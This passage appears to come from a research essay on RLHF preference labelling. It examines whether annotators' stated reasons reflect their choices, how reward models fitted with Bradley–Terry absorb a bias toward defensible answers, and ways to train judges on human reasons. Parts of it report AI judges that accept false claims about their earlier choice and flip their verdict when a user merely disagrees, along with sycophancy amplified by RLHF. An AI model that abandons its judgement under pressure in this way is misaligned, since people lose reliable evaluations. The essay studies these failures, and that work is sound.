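Many of the choices were probably also close. These annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who barely prefers one answer can easily defend the other. The result therefore probably applies best to the close calls where reason-based choice should matter, and less well to pairs with an obvious winner.

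The undetected swaps are better evidence about explanations than about preference labels, though Wu treats them as a problem for the labels. In ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, and the annotator chooses before she explains. Failing to notice a later swap doesn't make her choice wrong, but it does show that a fluent explanation is poor proof of how she chose. Explanations written after an undetected swap were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time, so a reviewer couldn't have found them by looking for short or hurried explanations.

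### Do AI judges remember their reasons?

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the mistake at most 1.5% of the time. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

The models had an advantage over the people, because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the choice, which a model could still use to detect the mistake. Four of the 15 models then accepted the mistake significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still caught nearly every mistake, and one accepted it less often. So a minority of the models seem to have relied on the text of their earlier reasons to notice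 the mistake.

Disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said, without giving a reason, that the other was much better and suggested reconsidering. Among the 13 models that Wu tested this way without a coding error, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. If a judge will argue for either answer on request, its explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

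All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current judges. The percentages also varied so much between models that a developer would have to test the judge it uses.

### What Nvidia's annotators wrote

The explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference average about 100 words, longer than the ones Wu collected. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia selected one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs and had a language model answer yes or no to questions such as whether it discussed "the correctness or completeness" of the answers. They found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% length and 8% complexity. They also asked about factors from Sharma and colleagues' study, and found that only 5.9% discussed what they called stylistic factors, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user.

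These figures are less reassuring than they look. The question about correctness also covered completeness, so "this answer covers more" would count as a comment on correctness. The model judged that only 16% of explanations discussed how truthful the answers were. The stylistic category covered tone but not presentation, which annotators wrote about quite often. Wang and colleagues counted good writing (38%), structure (13.5%) and conciseness (19.7%) separately, treating them as closely related to the qualities they wanted annotators to judge.

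Nvidia's annotators almost never wrote about assertiveness, which came up in 0.3% of explanations. They had different instructions from Hosking and colleagues' annotators, so they may have been less swayed by tone. Or tone may have influenced them without their mentioning it.

Wang and colleagues took each explanation from an annotator whose preference matched the overall label for that pair, and they left out explanations that didn't state which answer was better. The sample therefore includes fewer annotators who disagreed with the overall label or couldn't decide, and whose reasons might have been different.

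Wang and colleagues take the low figures for style and sycophancy as a sign that their guidelines worked and that annotators focused on substance. This is plausible because the guidelines emphasize correctness, but annotators could also have learned which reasons the guidelines accept. They had just rated both answers for correctness, coherence and other qualities, so those words were fresh in their minds when they wrote their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will cite such rules to explain a choice whether or not the rules guided it.

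An experiment could distinguish between these two accounts. Two groups would judge the same pairs, but one group's guidelines would add friendliness to the list of criteria. If annotators use the guidelines to choose, that group should choose friendlier answers more often. If they mainly use the guidelines to decide what to write, friendliness should appear in many more of that group's explanations while its choices stay about the same.

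A second experiment could look for causes that annotators don't report. Researchers would rewrite one answer in a firmer tone, keep every claim the same, and show each version to different annotators. If the firm version won more often and the annotators who chose it still wrote about correctness, tone would be affecting choices without appearing in the explanations. This wouldn't show whether annotators were hiding the influence of tone or didn't know about it. Nvidia's published explanations can't replace either experiment, because every annotator worked from the same guidelines and nobody varied the answers.

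Researchers would also need many explanations from each annotator. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. A classifier working from a single explanation could tell which of the four had written it 57% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With 50 explanations averaged together, it was right 96% of the time. Annotators have stable habits in how they explain their decisions, but the topic of the question obscures them in any single explanation.

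### Training a reward model on reasons

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't report the cause of a choice. "Answer A breaks the 100-character limit" is a claim about the answer that anyone can check by counting. A reward model trained to detect such faults might judge answers better than one trained only on which answer won.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training several versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One version learned to write the annotator's full justification and then name the better answer. Another learned only to name the better answer, and others learned to give each answer a score, which is the usual method. They tested the versions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. The overall score is the average across its four categories.

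| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then the winner | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The winner only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| A score (plain Bradley–Terry) | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| A score (best version) | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The six-point gap between 88.1 and 94.1 is not a fair measure of how reasons affected the model, because the best scoring model had several other advantages. Wang and colleagues first trained it on separate helpfulness ratings, then gave more weight to pairs with a strong preference, and then extrapolated the changes that training had made to its parameters. The plain Bradley–Terry model had none of these advantages and scored 91.5, only 1.5 points above the model that named the winner.

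The comparison between 88.1 and 90.0 is the cleanest test of the reasons themselves, but even that is hard to interpret. The model that wrote justifications learned by imitating the annotators' text word by word, so most of its training went into reproducing about 100 words of prose and only a little into predicting the winner. A poor result could mean that the reasons were uninformative or that imitation is a bad way to learn from them.

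The breakdown by category somewhat supports the second possibility. The justifications raised the score by 2.2 points on hard chat, where the model has to tell a good answer from a great one. Wang and colleagues consider this the category closest to their training data. Most of the overall loss came from reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Explanations of ordinary chat answers may have taught the model little about those subjects. However, these are differences between single training runs, and Wang and colleagues reported the best-scoring of several saved versions of each model, so a two-point gap isn't strong evidence.

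### Rewarding reasons instead of copying them

Newer reward models that reason before judging are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own comparison, names a winner and earns a reward if the winner matches the annotator's label. This training avoids copying human prose, but the model can earn the reward with a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck, whereas in a mathematics problem a wrong argument rarely leads to the right number. They tested several models on HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset in which annotators also explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique alongside a correct verdict 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time.

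"Flawed" here mostly means unlike what the human annotator wrote, so a model that found a real error the annotator had missed could count as wrong. The researchers checked their measure on 49 examples, and the version they used for training matched their own verdict on the critique 86% of the time. They then gave models an extra reward when the models' main criticisms resembled the annotator's. Two models trained this way predicted held-out labels better than the same models trained on labels alone.

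That test still used annotators' labels, so the improvement could come from imitating annotators' habits more closely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* because they also measured performance on JudgeBench, which covers difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They broke the explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and discarded general statements of opinion. A model earned its full reward only if it picked the right winner and listed the annotator's points, preferably near the top. The comparison model had the same training but earned its reward only for picking the right winner.

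On JudgeBench, the reasons raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 70.0 to 79.1 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 75.7 to 82.0. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can assess quality despite differences in style, the gains were about three points for the smaller model and two for the larger. At least the concrete reasons therefore seem to contain information about quality that the labels alone don't supply, since reasons that only justified choices made on other grounds would be unlikely to help a model judge mathematics and code.

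Training on labels alone also made the models' own explanations worse. The share of points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and points about style alone became more common. Rewarding human-like reasons almost eliminated the one-sided praise. Rewarding only the reasons, and not the choice of winner, failed because the model then chose winners that contradicted its reasons.

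A language model trained with the new judge also benefited. It scored 69.1 on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0 for a model trained with the labels-only judge. On other hard prompts the improvement was smaller (21.2 against 19.1), and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Written explanations are expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to get more use from a small number of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes turning human critiques into reusable criteria and applying those criteria to data that has only labels. In its experiments, this method consistently improved results across seven reward-model benchmarks.

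These results suggest that the training method was responsible for much of Nvidia's 2024 finding, but they don't overturn it. No study here trains both kinds of model on the same explanations, and the newer work compares reasoning judges with each other, not with a scoring model trained on the same data. It is still unclear whether using reasons would work better than a well-built Bradley–Terry model for the same annotation budget.

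The newer methods also use the annotator's reasons as the standard to match. Discarding vague opinions removes "I like it" but would keep "B explains the mechanism in three numbered steps", which is specific and true of the confident, wrong answer about aeroplane wings. A model rewarded for repeating that point learns to treat numbered steps as a reason to prefer an answer, even when the second step is false.

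## How the Bradley–Terry model misreads a choice made for its justifiability

Suppose annotators weigh two things when they compare answers: how good each answer is, and how easily they could defend choosing it. A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices:

P(A over B) = s(dq + g × dj)

Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), dq is A's quality minus B's, and dj is A's justifiability minus B's. The weight g sets how much justifiability counts. If g is zero, annotators respond only to quality, and this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

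Nobody has measured g for annotators, and it may be close to zero. The formula shows what a developer would get from the labels if g is not close to zero.

### What the fitted scores contain

The developer fits the ordinary formula, P(A over B) = s(rA - rB), to these choices. The best scores are

r = q + g × j

because the gap between two of them is then dq + g × dj, which is what drives the choices. The developer takes r for quality, but it is quality plus a bonus for being easy to defend.

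The Bradley–Terry model can fit these choices perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the mistake. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model can exactly reproduce a set of choices when the odds of choosing A over B equal a positive number that belongs to A divided by one that belongs to B. Here each answer's number is exp(q + g × j), so the condition holds. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, standard training then recovers the true choice probabilities. The reward model would therefore predict new labels from the same annotators as well as any model could.

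In the invented pair about aeroplane wings, suppose the confident, wrong answer B is 0.5 lower in quality than the correct answer A but 1 higher in justifiability, and g, the weight on justifiability, is 0.8. B's advantage is then -0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and s(0.3) is 0.57, so annotators choose B 57% of the time. If they cared only about quality, they would choose it 38% of the time. The reward model scores B 0.3 above A when it should score B 0.5 below A.

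B wins most comparisons when g × dj is larger than its deficit in quality. With these numbers, its lead in justifiability has to exceed 0.625. If the lead were only 0.5, B would win 48% of the time. Most labels would still be correct, but the reward model would score B only 0.1 lower. If the better answer is also easier to defend, the bias makes it win more often. With a lead of 0.5 in quality and 1 in justifiability, its win rate rises from 62% to 79%. The labels are then correct more often than without the bias, but they exaggerate the gap in quality.

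If B is the worse answer, random error can't explain its 57% win rate. Some versions of the formula multiply the gap in scores by a constant that represents how reliably annotators choose, but any positive constant leaves the worse answer's win rate below 50%. To fit a majority for B, the model has to score B higher.

### When the average score escapes the bias

When annotators prefer answers with some feature in most comparisons, that feature's average score doesn't always rise. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the exact condition under which it rises when the feature is agreement with a user's false belief. The same algebra works for any feature an answer either has or lacks, such as a firm tone.

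When only one answer in a pair has the feature, that answer's win rate p can be converted into log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)). If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices, answers with the feature get a higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive.

Log-odds give lopsided results a lot of weight. Suppose firm answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the firm answer contains a blatant error. Firm answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 - 0.1 × 4.60, or about -0.09, so on average they score slightly lower than the other answers. Annotators who punish obvious errors severely can therefore lower a feature's average score, even if they favour the feature in every pair without such an error.

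Shapira and colleagues also looked for the tilt in public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This doesn't show that annotators caused the tilt, since a reward model may also fail to distinguish true answers from false ones.

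### Why more labels don't help

With 100 labels on the wing pair, a developer would estimate B's lead at about 0.3, with a 95% interval from -0.1 to 0.7. With 10,000 labels, the interval would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.34. The true value, -0.5, lies outside both intervals, so the extra labels would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

Majority voting increases this error. If five annotators each have a 57% chance of choosing B, the majority chooses it about 64% of the time. With 101 annotators, this rises to about 93%. A reward model trained on the five-person majorities would score B 0.56 higher, nearly twice the gap in the individual labels. Voting improves accuracy only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

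Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate this problem from the related one of annotators who resemble each other. They study stress during annotation, but the same arithmetic applies to pressure to justify a choice. If conditions shift a fraction f of the labels by d percentage points, the pooled result shifts by f × d, however many labels there are. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points, which turns an even split into 53–47 and adds 0.12 to the reward gap.

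Similarity between annotators doesn't change that shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Annotators who work for the same company under the same rules may choose alike, so each adds less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together, these annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an even split is then about 14 percentage points instead of about 3, which is enough to hide a 3-point shift. Nobody has measured the correlation among real annotators, so these values are illustrative.

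Mixing different kinds of annotators doesn't solve the problem either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Examples include an annotator's expertise and a requirement to explain her choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons each answer wins, a rule election theorists call the Borda count.

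The share of comparisons an answer wins doesn't show how strong each annotator's reason was. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators know that B's second step is false, while the other 60 see little difference between the answers but find B slightly easier to defend. If they all vote accordingly, B wins 60–40, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than the other answer. The model gives the annotators who know about a serious error no more weight per vote than those who only found B easier to defend.

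### Reward gaps from the 1993 experiments

The same conversion turns the effects in Shafir and colleagues' paper into the reward gaps a developer would see. If a share p of people choose one of two options, the implied reward gap is ln(p/(1 - p)). With three options, the gap between any two is the log of the ratio of their shares. This standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model predicts that adding a third option won't change the gap between the first two.

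| Options compared | Condition | Shares | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gift packages of equal value | Choosing | 88% v 12% | 1.99 |
| Parent B v Parent A | Awarding custody | 64% v 36% | +0.58 |
| Parent B v Parent A | Denying custody | 45% v 55% | -0.20 |
| Cross pen v $6 | No other option | 36% v 64% | -0.58 |
| Cross pen v $6 | Worse pen added | 46% v 52% | -0.12 |
| $180 Panasonic v $110 Emerson | No other option | 43% v 57% | -0.28 |
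| $180 Panasonic v $110 Emerson | $200 Panasonic added | 60% v 27% | +0.80 |
| $240 camera v $170 camera | No other option | 50% v 50% | 0 |
| $240 camera v $170 camera | $470 camera added | 57% v about 21% | About +1.0 |

For the denial question, the table gives the share who would let each parent keep custody.

The largest gap comes from Slovic's gift packages, which each person had declared equal. Independent replications of that result are hard to find. A gap of 1.99 would be a serious error in a reward model, but it might not appear in pooled labels. The 88% are the people who chose the package that was better on whatever they personally considered more important. If half of them cared more about cash and half about coupons, their choices would cancel out and the pooled gap would be zero.

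The error appears when most people agree on what matters. Suppose 70% of people care more about cash and the 88% applies equally to both groups. The package with more cash then wins 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% = 65% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.63. If 90% care more about cash, the gap is 1.41.

Shared guidelines such as Nvidia's encourage this kind of agreement because annotators all break ties by the same criteria. This makes labels more consistent, which developers usually want, but it also stops annotators' individual tie-breaking habits from cancelling out.

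If the guidelines count formatting as a merit, the tidier answer should score higher, but that doesn't justify the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry formula bases the gap on the share of annotators who pick an answer, regardless of how much better they think it is. An answer picked by 88 of 100 annotators gets a lead of 1.99, whether they chose it because it is slightly tidier or because its rival contains a dangerous error. Asking annotators how much better an answer is, as Nvidia did, can partly correct this.

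In the custody problem, no single gap fits both questions. A developer who pooled equal numbers of answers to each would get a gap of 0.18, which fits neither. Wu points out that the usual method relies on preferences staying the same however they are elicited, so that scores from different wordings and contexts are interchangeable.

Replications of the custody problem differ even on whether awarding or denying gives the higher score. The Many Labs 2 figures convert to -0.18 when awarding and +0.10 when denying, while Shafir and Cheek's first updated version gives +0.90 and -0.28. Asking annotators which answer to discard instead of which to keep could change the scores, but nobody could predict the direction.

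The gaps in the last six rows change when they should stay constant. However, a rerun of the pen study didn't reproduce its result, and the attraction effect is reliable only when numbers describe the options.

### Two answers or more

An ordinary preference label compares two answers, so only the effects that can occur with two options can influence it. With two options, annotators can still break a tie by the more important attribute, decide differently when asked to choose than when asked to reject, or count an irrelevant extra or a bad reason against an answer.

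The attraction and compromise effects require at least three options, and annotators can put off a choice only if the interface lets them. If annotators rank several answers and the developer splits each ranking into pairs, the reward model is trained on "A beat B" without the inferior answer that was also on the screen and helped A win.

The model's fit can reveal the error only if an answer's justifiability depends on which answer it is compared with. If numbered steps make an answer easier to defend against any rival, the model includes that advantage in the answer's score and still fits perfectly. But an answer may be easy to defend against one rival because it is shorter and against another because it has references. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that when different attributes decide different comparisons, preferences can form a cycle, with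 A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these results. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50–50 for each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The developer's choice of which answers to compare therefore affects the scores.

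A developer who saw a circle like this would know that something was wrong. But many datasets contain only two answers to each prompt, so a circle can't appear, and a flexible enough model can fit any pair by setting the gap between the two scores to match the win rate.

### Why choices can't separate quality from justifiability

In the wing example, B is 0.5 worse in quality but gains 0.8 from justifiability, so it has a net advantage of 0.3 and wins 57% of the time. It would win just as often if it were 0.3 better and annotators ignored justifiability, or if it were 0.1 worse and they gave justifiability half as much weight. Moving any amount of g × j into quality on every pair also leaves the predictions unchanged. Because all these explanations predict identical labels, a developer can't tell which is right by using a larger dataset or a larger reward model.

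Measuring justifiability isn't enough either. A developer could ask other people how easy each answer would be to defend and add their ratings to the formula, as LMArena did with length. The fitted weight would combine annotators' bias with any real benefit of defensible answers. For instance, clear steps may help a reader follow a correct explanation. If the benefit contributes 0.5 and the bias 0.3, the fitted weight is 0.8, and subtracting all of it would penalise answers for being useful.

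Checking annotators for consistency would not catch one who always picks the tidier answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, address a different problem. They argue that some labels reflect no preference at all, and suggest looking for people who respond differently to equivalent questions. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They acknowledge a similar gap in that someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" looks reliable even though their labels measure the wrong thing.

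To separate quality from justifiability, the developer needs something to vary besides the choices themselves:

- **The need to justify.** Two groups judge the same pairs, and only one has to give reasons. If B wins 57% of the time with reasons and 45% without, its log-odds fall from 0.30 to -0.20, so the requirement added 0.5 to its lead. Some bias may remain, because people also justify choices to themselves. In the wing example, B's true gap is -0.5, so another 0.3 would still be hidden.
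- **How defensible an answer is.** A researcher rewrites an answer to make it easier to defend without making it better. The true quality gap between the two versions is then zero, and whatever gap annotators' choices imply is bias. The hard part is to be sure that the rewrite left quality unchanged.
- **The source of the quality judgement.** Experts with enough time, or tasks with checkable answers, give a separate estimate of dq for some pairs. The developer can then see how far the ordinary labels depart from it.

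*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the rewriting approach to test preference models, which stand in for human judges. It compares answers that differ in one surface feature and reports that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Because the human majority is the standard, this comparison reveals biases the models have beyond those of the people but can't reveal biases that the models and people share.

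*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices can't recover how preferences vary among different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Such rankings might help a developer distinguish the engineers in the wing example from everyone else. If all annotators share a habit, though, their rankings will reflect it just as their pairwise choices do.

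### When predicting choices is enough

For some purposes, a developer only needs the reward model to predict annotators' choices, not to explain them. If an arena operator wants to forecast next month's votes, and the voters, the answers and the website stay much the same, q + g × j is the right quantity to estimate. Removing the bonus would make the forecasts worse.

It can also be reasonable to train on preferences formed on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. This is a weak preference with a measurable strength, and a model can sensibly learn from it if the contexts differ in which legitimate considerations they bring to mind. They object when choices vary with features a model shouldn't learn, such as surface wording or the order of the answers.

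Justifiability can be part of quality. A lawyer who has to defend advice to a client may need an answer with clear reasons and sources, and would rightly mark down one without them. In that case, the score should include some of the bonus for justifiability.

Predicting annotators' choices is not enough when the developer uses the scores in a different setting. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that researchers infer rewards instead of copying people's behaviour so that they can use the rewards in new situations. Someone who reads an explanation of how wings work doesn't have to fill in a comment box, but the score still includes 0.8 × j, which reflects the annotator's need for a defensible choice.

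The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on held-out labels, can't detect this. It measures how well the model predicts more choices by the same kind of annotators under the same conditions, and the biased model in the wing example passes perfectly.

### When the assumed model of people is wrong

A model is misspecified when its assumptions don't match how the data arose. Bradley–Terry with no term for justifiability is one example. A broader literature studies what happens when a machine infers someone's goals from a wrong account of their behaviour. Much of it concerns robots, games and simulations, where researchers can know the true goals.

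Hong and colleagues asked how wrong the model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Their worst case is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. They can construct such a person for any set of observed actions in their setting, but the construction is artificial because the person's departures from the model have to fall on precisely the actions in the data.

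Their other, more encouraging result is that if behaviour changes smoothly enough with the reward, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the wing example, treated as a single step, the developer's model predicts that B should win 38% of the time, but B actually wins 57%, a divergence of 0.079. For gaps between -0.5 and 0.3 the constant is about 8.5, so the bound is about 0.67. The actual squared error is 0.8², or 0.64.

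A more accurate model of how annotators choose should therefore give more accurate rewards, and a slightly wrong model shouldn't usually be disastrous. Hong and colleagues found this in simulated tasks and in a moon-landing game with human players. But an error in the rewards that is only proportional to the error in the model can still rank the wrong answer first, as it does here.

*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that modelling a person's irrationality wrongly can harm reward inference more than the irrationality itself does. In simulations, treating a biased person as merely noisy harmed the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of bias did. A short-sighted person may take a route because she can see only the nearby reward. An algorithm that assumes she saw every reward will infer that she didn't want the larger one further on.

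*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives an example closer to annotation. A shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this wrongly infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot takes the worst possible feedback at face value and learns the opposite of what the person wants. An annotator who can't check the physics in the wing answers is in much the same position as the shopper.

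### Modelling what people believe

One remedy is to work out what the person thought she was choosing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only appeared to grasp the ball because it was between the ball and the camera. A system with a model of the viewers' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, which they wanted, instead of to hovering in front of the camera.

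The same approach would help with an annotator who picks the wrong wing answer because she believes it, but not with one who suspects that A is right and picks B because she can defend it. A system that used her beliefs to interpret that choice would learn that she prefers answers she thinks are probably false.

Even perfect knowledge of annotators' beliefs may not reveal what they value. If annotators always believe that answers with numbered steps are correct, their choices can't show whether they value the steps or the correctness. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In this example, some annotators would have to see answers with numbered steps that they believed were wrong.

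Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied people's beliefs about what the machine can do. A short road along a cliff is better than a longer, safer one only if the driver is skilled, so someone comparing the two has to guess how skilled the driver will be. In their model, people judge each action by how well they expect the machine to act afterwards. If a labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained machine loses at most δ/(1 - γ), where γ is the weight it gives to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error. The proof assumes a simple setting with noiseless preferences.

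They then trained simulated agents that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. When half the moves were random, agents earned -7.36 on average if the simulated labeller knew this and -8.45 if the labeller assumed the agents controlled every move. But when only 10% of moves were random, the labeller who assumed full control produced the better agent (3.11 against 1.47).

In one study, human participants watched a car either drive safely or crash, then compared pairs of driving videos. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Each group had 46 people, and neither differed significantly from a third group that saw no introductory video. The analysis excluded many participants who had failed attention checks and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

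Beliefs about future performance probably matter less when an annotator compares two finished texts, but researchers could vary the need to justify a choice in the same way.

### Correcting the model or the labels

If people don't choose the way the formula assumes, a developer could try to get them to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by giving people extra information, training them to follow a particular preference model, or changing the question they were asked. Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. The tasks involved sequences of decisions, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers.

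*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the more ambitious alternative of learning people's biases from data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier attempts, which proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as the identification problem would suggest.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trust some labels less than others. They multiply the reward gap by β, which represents how reliably people choose. β is usually a constant, but they let it vary from label to label. A language model estimates the chance that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. As that chance rises, β falls from near 1 towards 0, and the label has less effect on training.

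The test used questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose unbiased answers more often than models trained with a fixed β.

When the biased answer gets three labels for every one the sound answer gets, the fitted scores rank the sound answer first only if its labels have more than three times the β of the others. The labels alone would never produce that ranking, so the improvement depends on the language model's judgment of which answer shows bias. If the language model also favors tidy, confident answers, it will give full weight to the labels that most need correcting.

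## Models of choice that include reasons

Horter and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry formula and trusted some labels less than others. A developer could instead change the formula so that a choice depends on the available reasons or the other options. Adding g × j to quality is the simplest such change, but labels alone can't separate the two terms. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have written richer models, some of which let an observer infer a preference that a person's choices partly hide. Most of these models need choices from three or more options, which preference labels rarely include.

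### Advantages over the other options

*Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) models an option's value as having two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, where the weights can change with the background, such as the options a person saw earlier. The second comes from comparing the option with each of the others on offer.

In each comparison, an option's value is its advantages divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. A large disadvantage counts for proportionally more than a small one. Suppose three answers score 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 on completeness and formatting, and that a 1-point disadvantage counts as 2 and a 2-point disadvantage counts as 6. The middle answer gets 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 against each of the others, for a total of 0.67. Each extreme answer gets 1/3 against the middle one and 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4 against the other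 extreme, for a total of 0.58. The middle answer therefore has the highest total even though all three answers have 2 points across completeness and formatting, which is the compromise effect. The attraction effect follows because an option that beats another on everything has no disadvantages against it and gets the maximum value of 1.

An observer who knew the attributes, their weights and the strength of the comparisons could subtract the second part and keep the first as an estimate of value. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander point out in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) that a researcher has to supply the attributes and weights by hand, because the 1993 model has no procedure for learning them from choices. The model also doesn't include an audience, so it can explain why Simonson's students showed a larger attraction effect when they expected review only if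 we assume that review strengthens the comparisons.

### Choosing among the options one can defend

An annotator may suspect that one answer is better but be unable to say why. *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) has the theory that best fits this case. In it, a person has a preference order and a set of rationales. Each rationale ranks some options above others, and its ranking needn't match the person's preferences. An option is defensible if at least one rationale ranks it above every other available option. The person chooses the defensible option she most prefers.

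In their example, a woman likes going to a film best, working second, and visiting a relative in hospital least. When she can only choose between the film and work, she goes to the film, using the excuse that work isn't pressing. When she could also visit the relative, that excuse justifies the visit instead of the film. She can still justify working by saying that work is pressing, so she works, which she prefers to the visit.

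Now suppose an annotator's guidelines accept two reasons for a choice, "more complete" and "better formatted". She sees a long answer, which is the most complete, a tidy answer, which is the best formatted, and a plain answer, which she suspects is the most accurate. She prefers the plain answer, then the long one, then the tidy one, but she can't point to an error in the long or tidy answer. The table shows her choices if the plain answer is the worst on both completeness and formatting, and if it is second on both.

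| Answers on offer | Plain answer worst on both | Plain answer second on both |
|---|---|---|
| Long and tidy | Long | Long |
| Long and plain | Long | Plain |
| Tidy and plain | Tidy | Plain |
| All three | Long | Long |

If the plain answer is the worst on both counts, neither reason supports it, so she never chooses it, even though she prefers it. Her choices match those of someone who likes the long answer best and the plain one least. A reward model trained on her choices would therefore rank the plain answer last.

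Suppose an annotator judges three answers on completeness and formatting. The long answer is the most complete, the tidy answer is the best formatted, and the plain answer is second on both. If she compares the plain answer with just one of the others, she can justify choosing it, because it is better formatted than the long answer and more complete than the tidy one. When she sees all three, the plain answer is neither the most complete nor the best formatted, so she chooses the long one instead.

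That second set of choices reveals that she prefers the plain answer to the long one. She chose the long answer from all three, so she had a reason to rank it above both others. The same reason would have justified choosing it in the pair, but she chose the plain answer there. The choices don't prove that she also prefers the plain answer to the tidy one, because she never chose the tidy answer when the plain one was available and may have had no reason to.

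Cherepanov and colleagues prove that two choices directly reveal a preference when someone picks x from a small set that also contains y, and picks y from a larger set that contains all of the small one. Pairwise labels never produce this pattern, because no pair of answers contains another pair.

When choices show no such conflict, Cherepanov and colleagues suggest assuming the fewest constraints that fit them, which leads back to the usual assumption that people prefer what they choose. This default is sensible, but it fails for an annotator who prefers the plain answer and can never justify choosing it.

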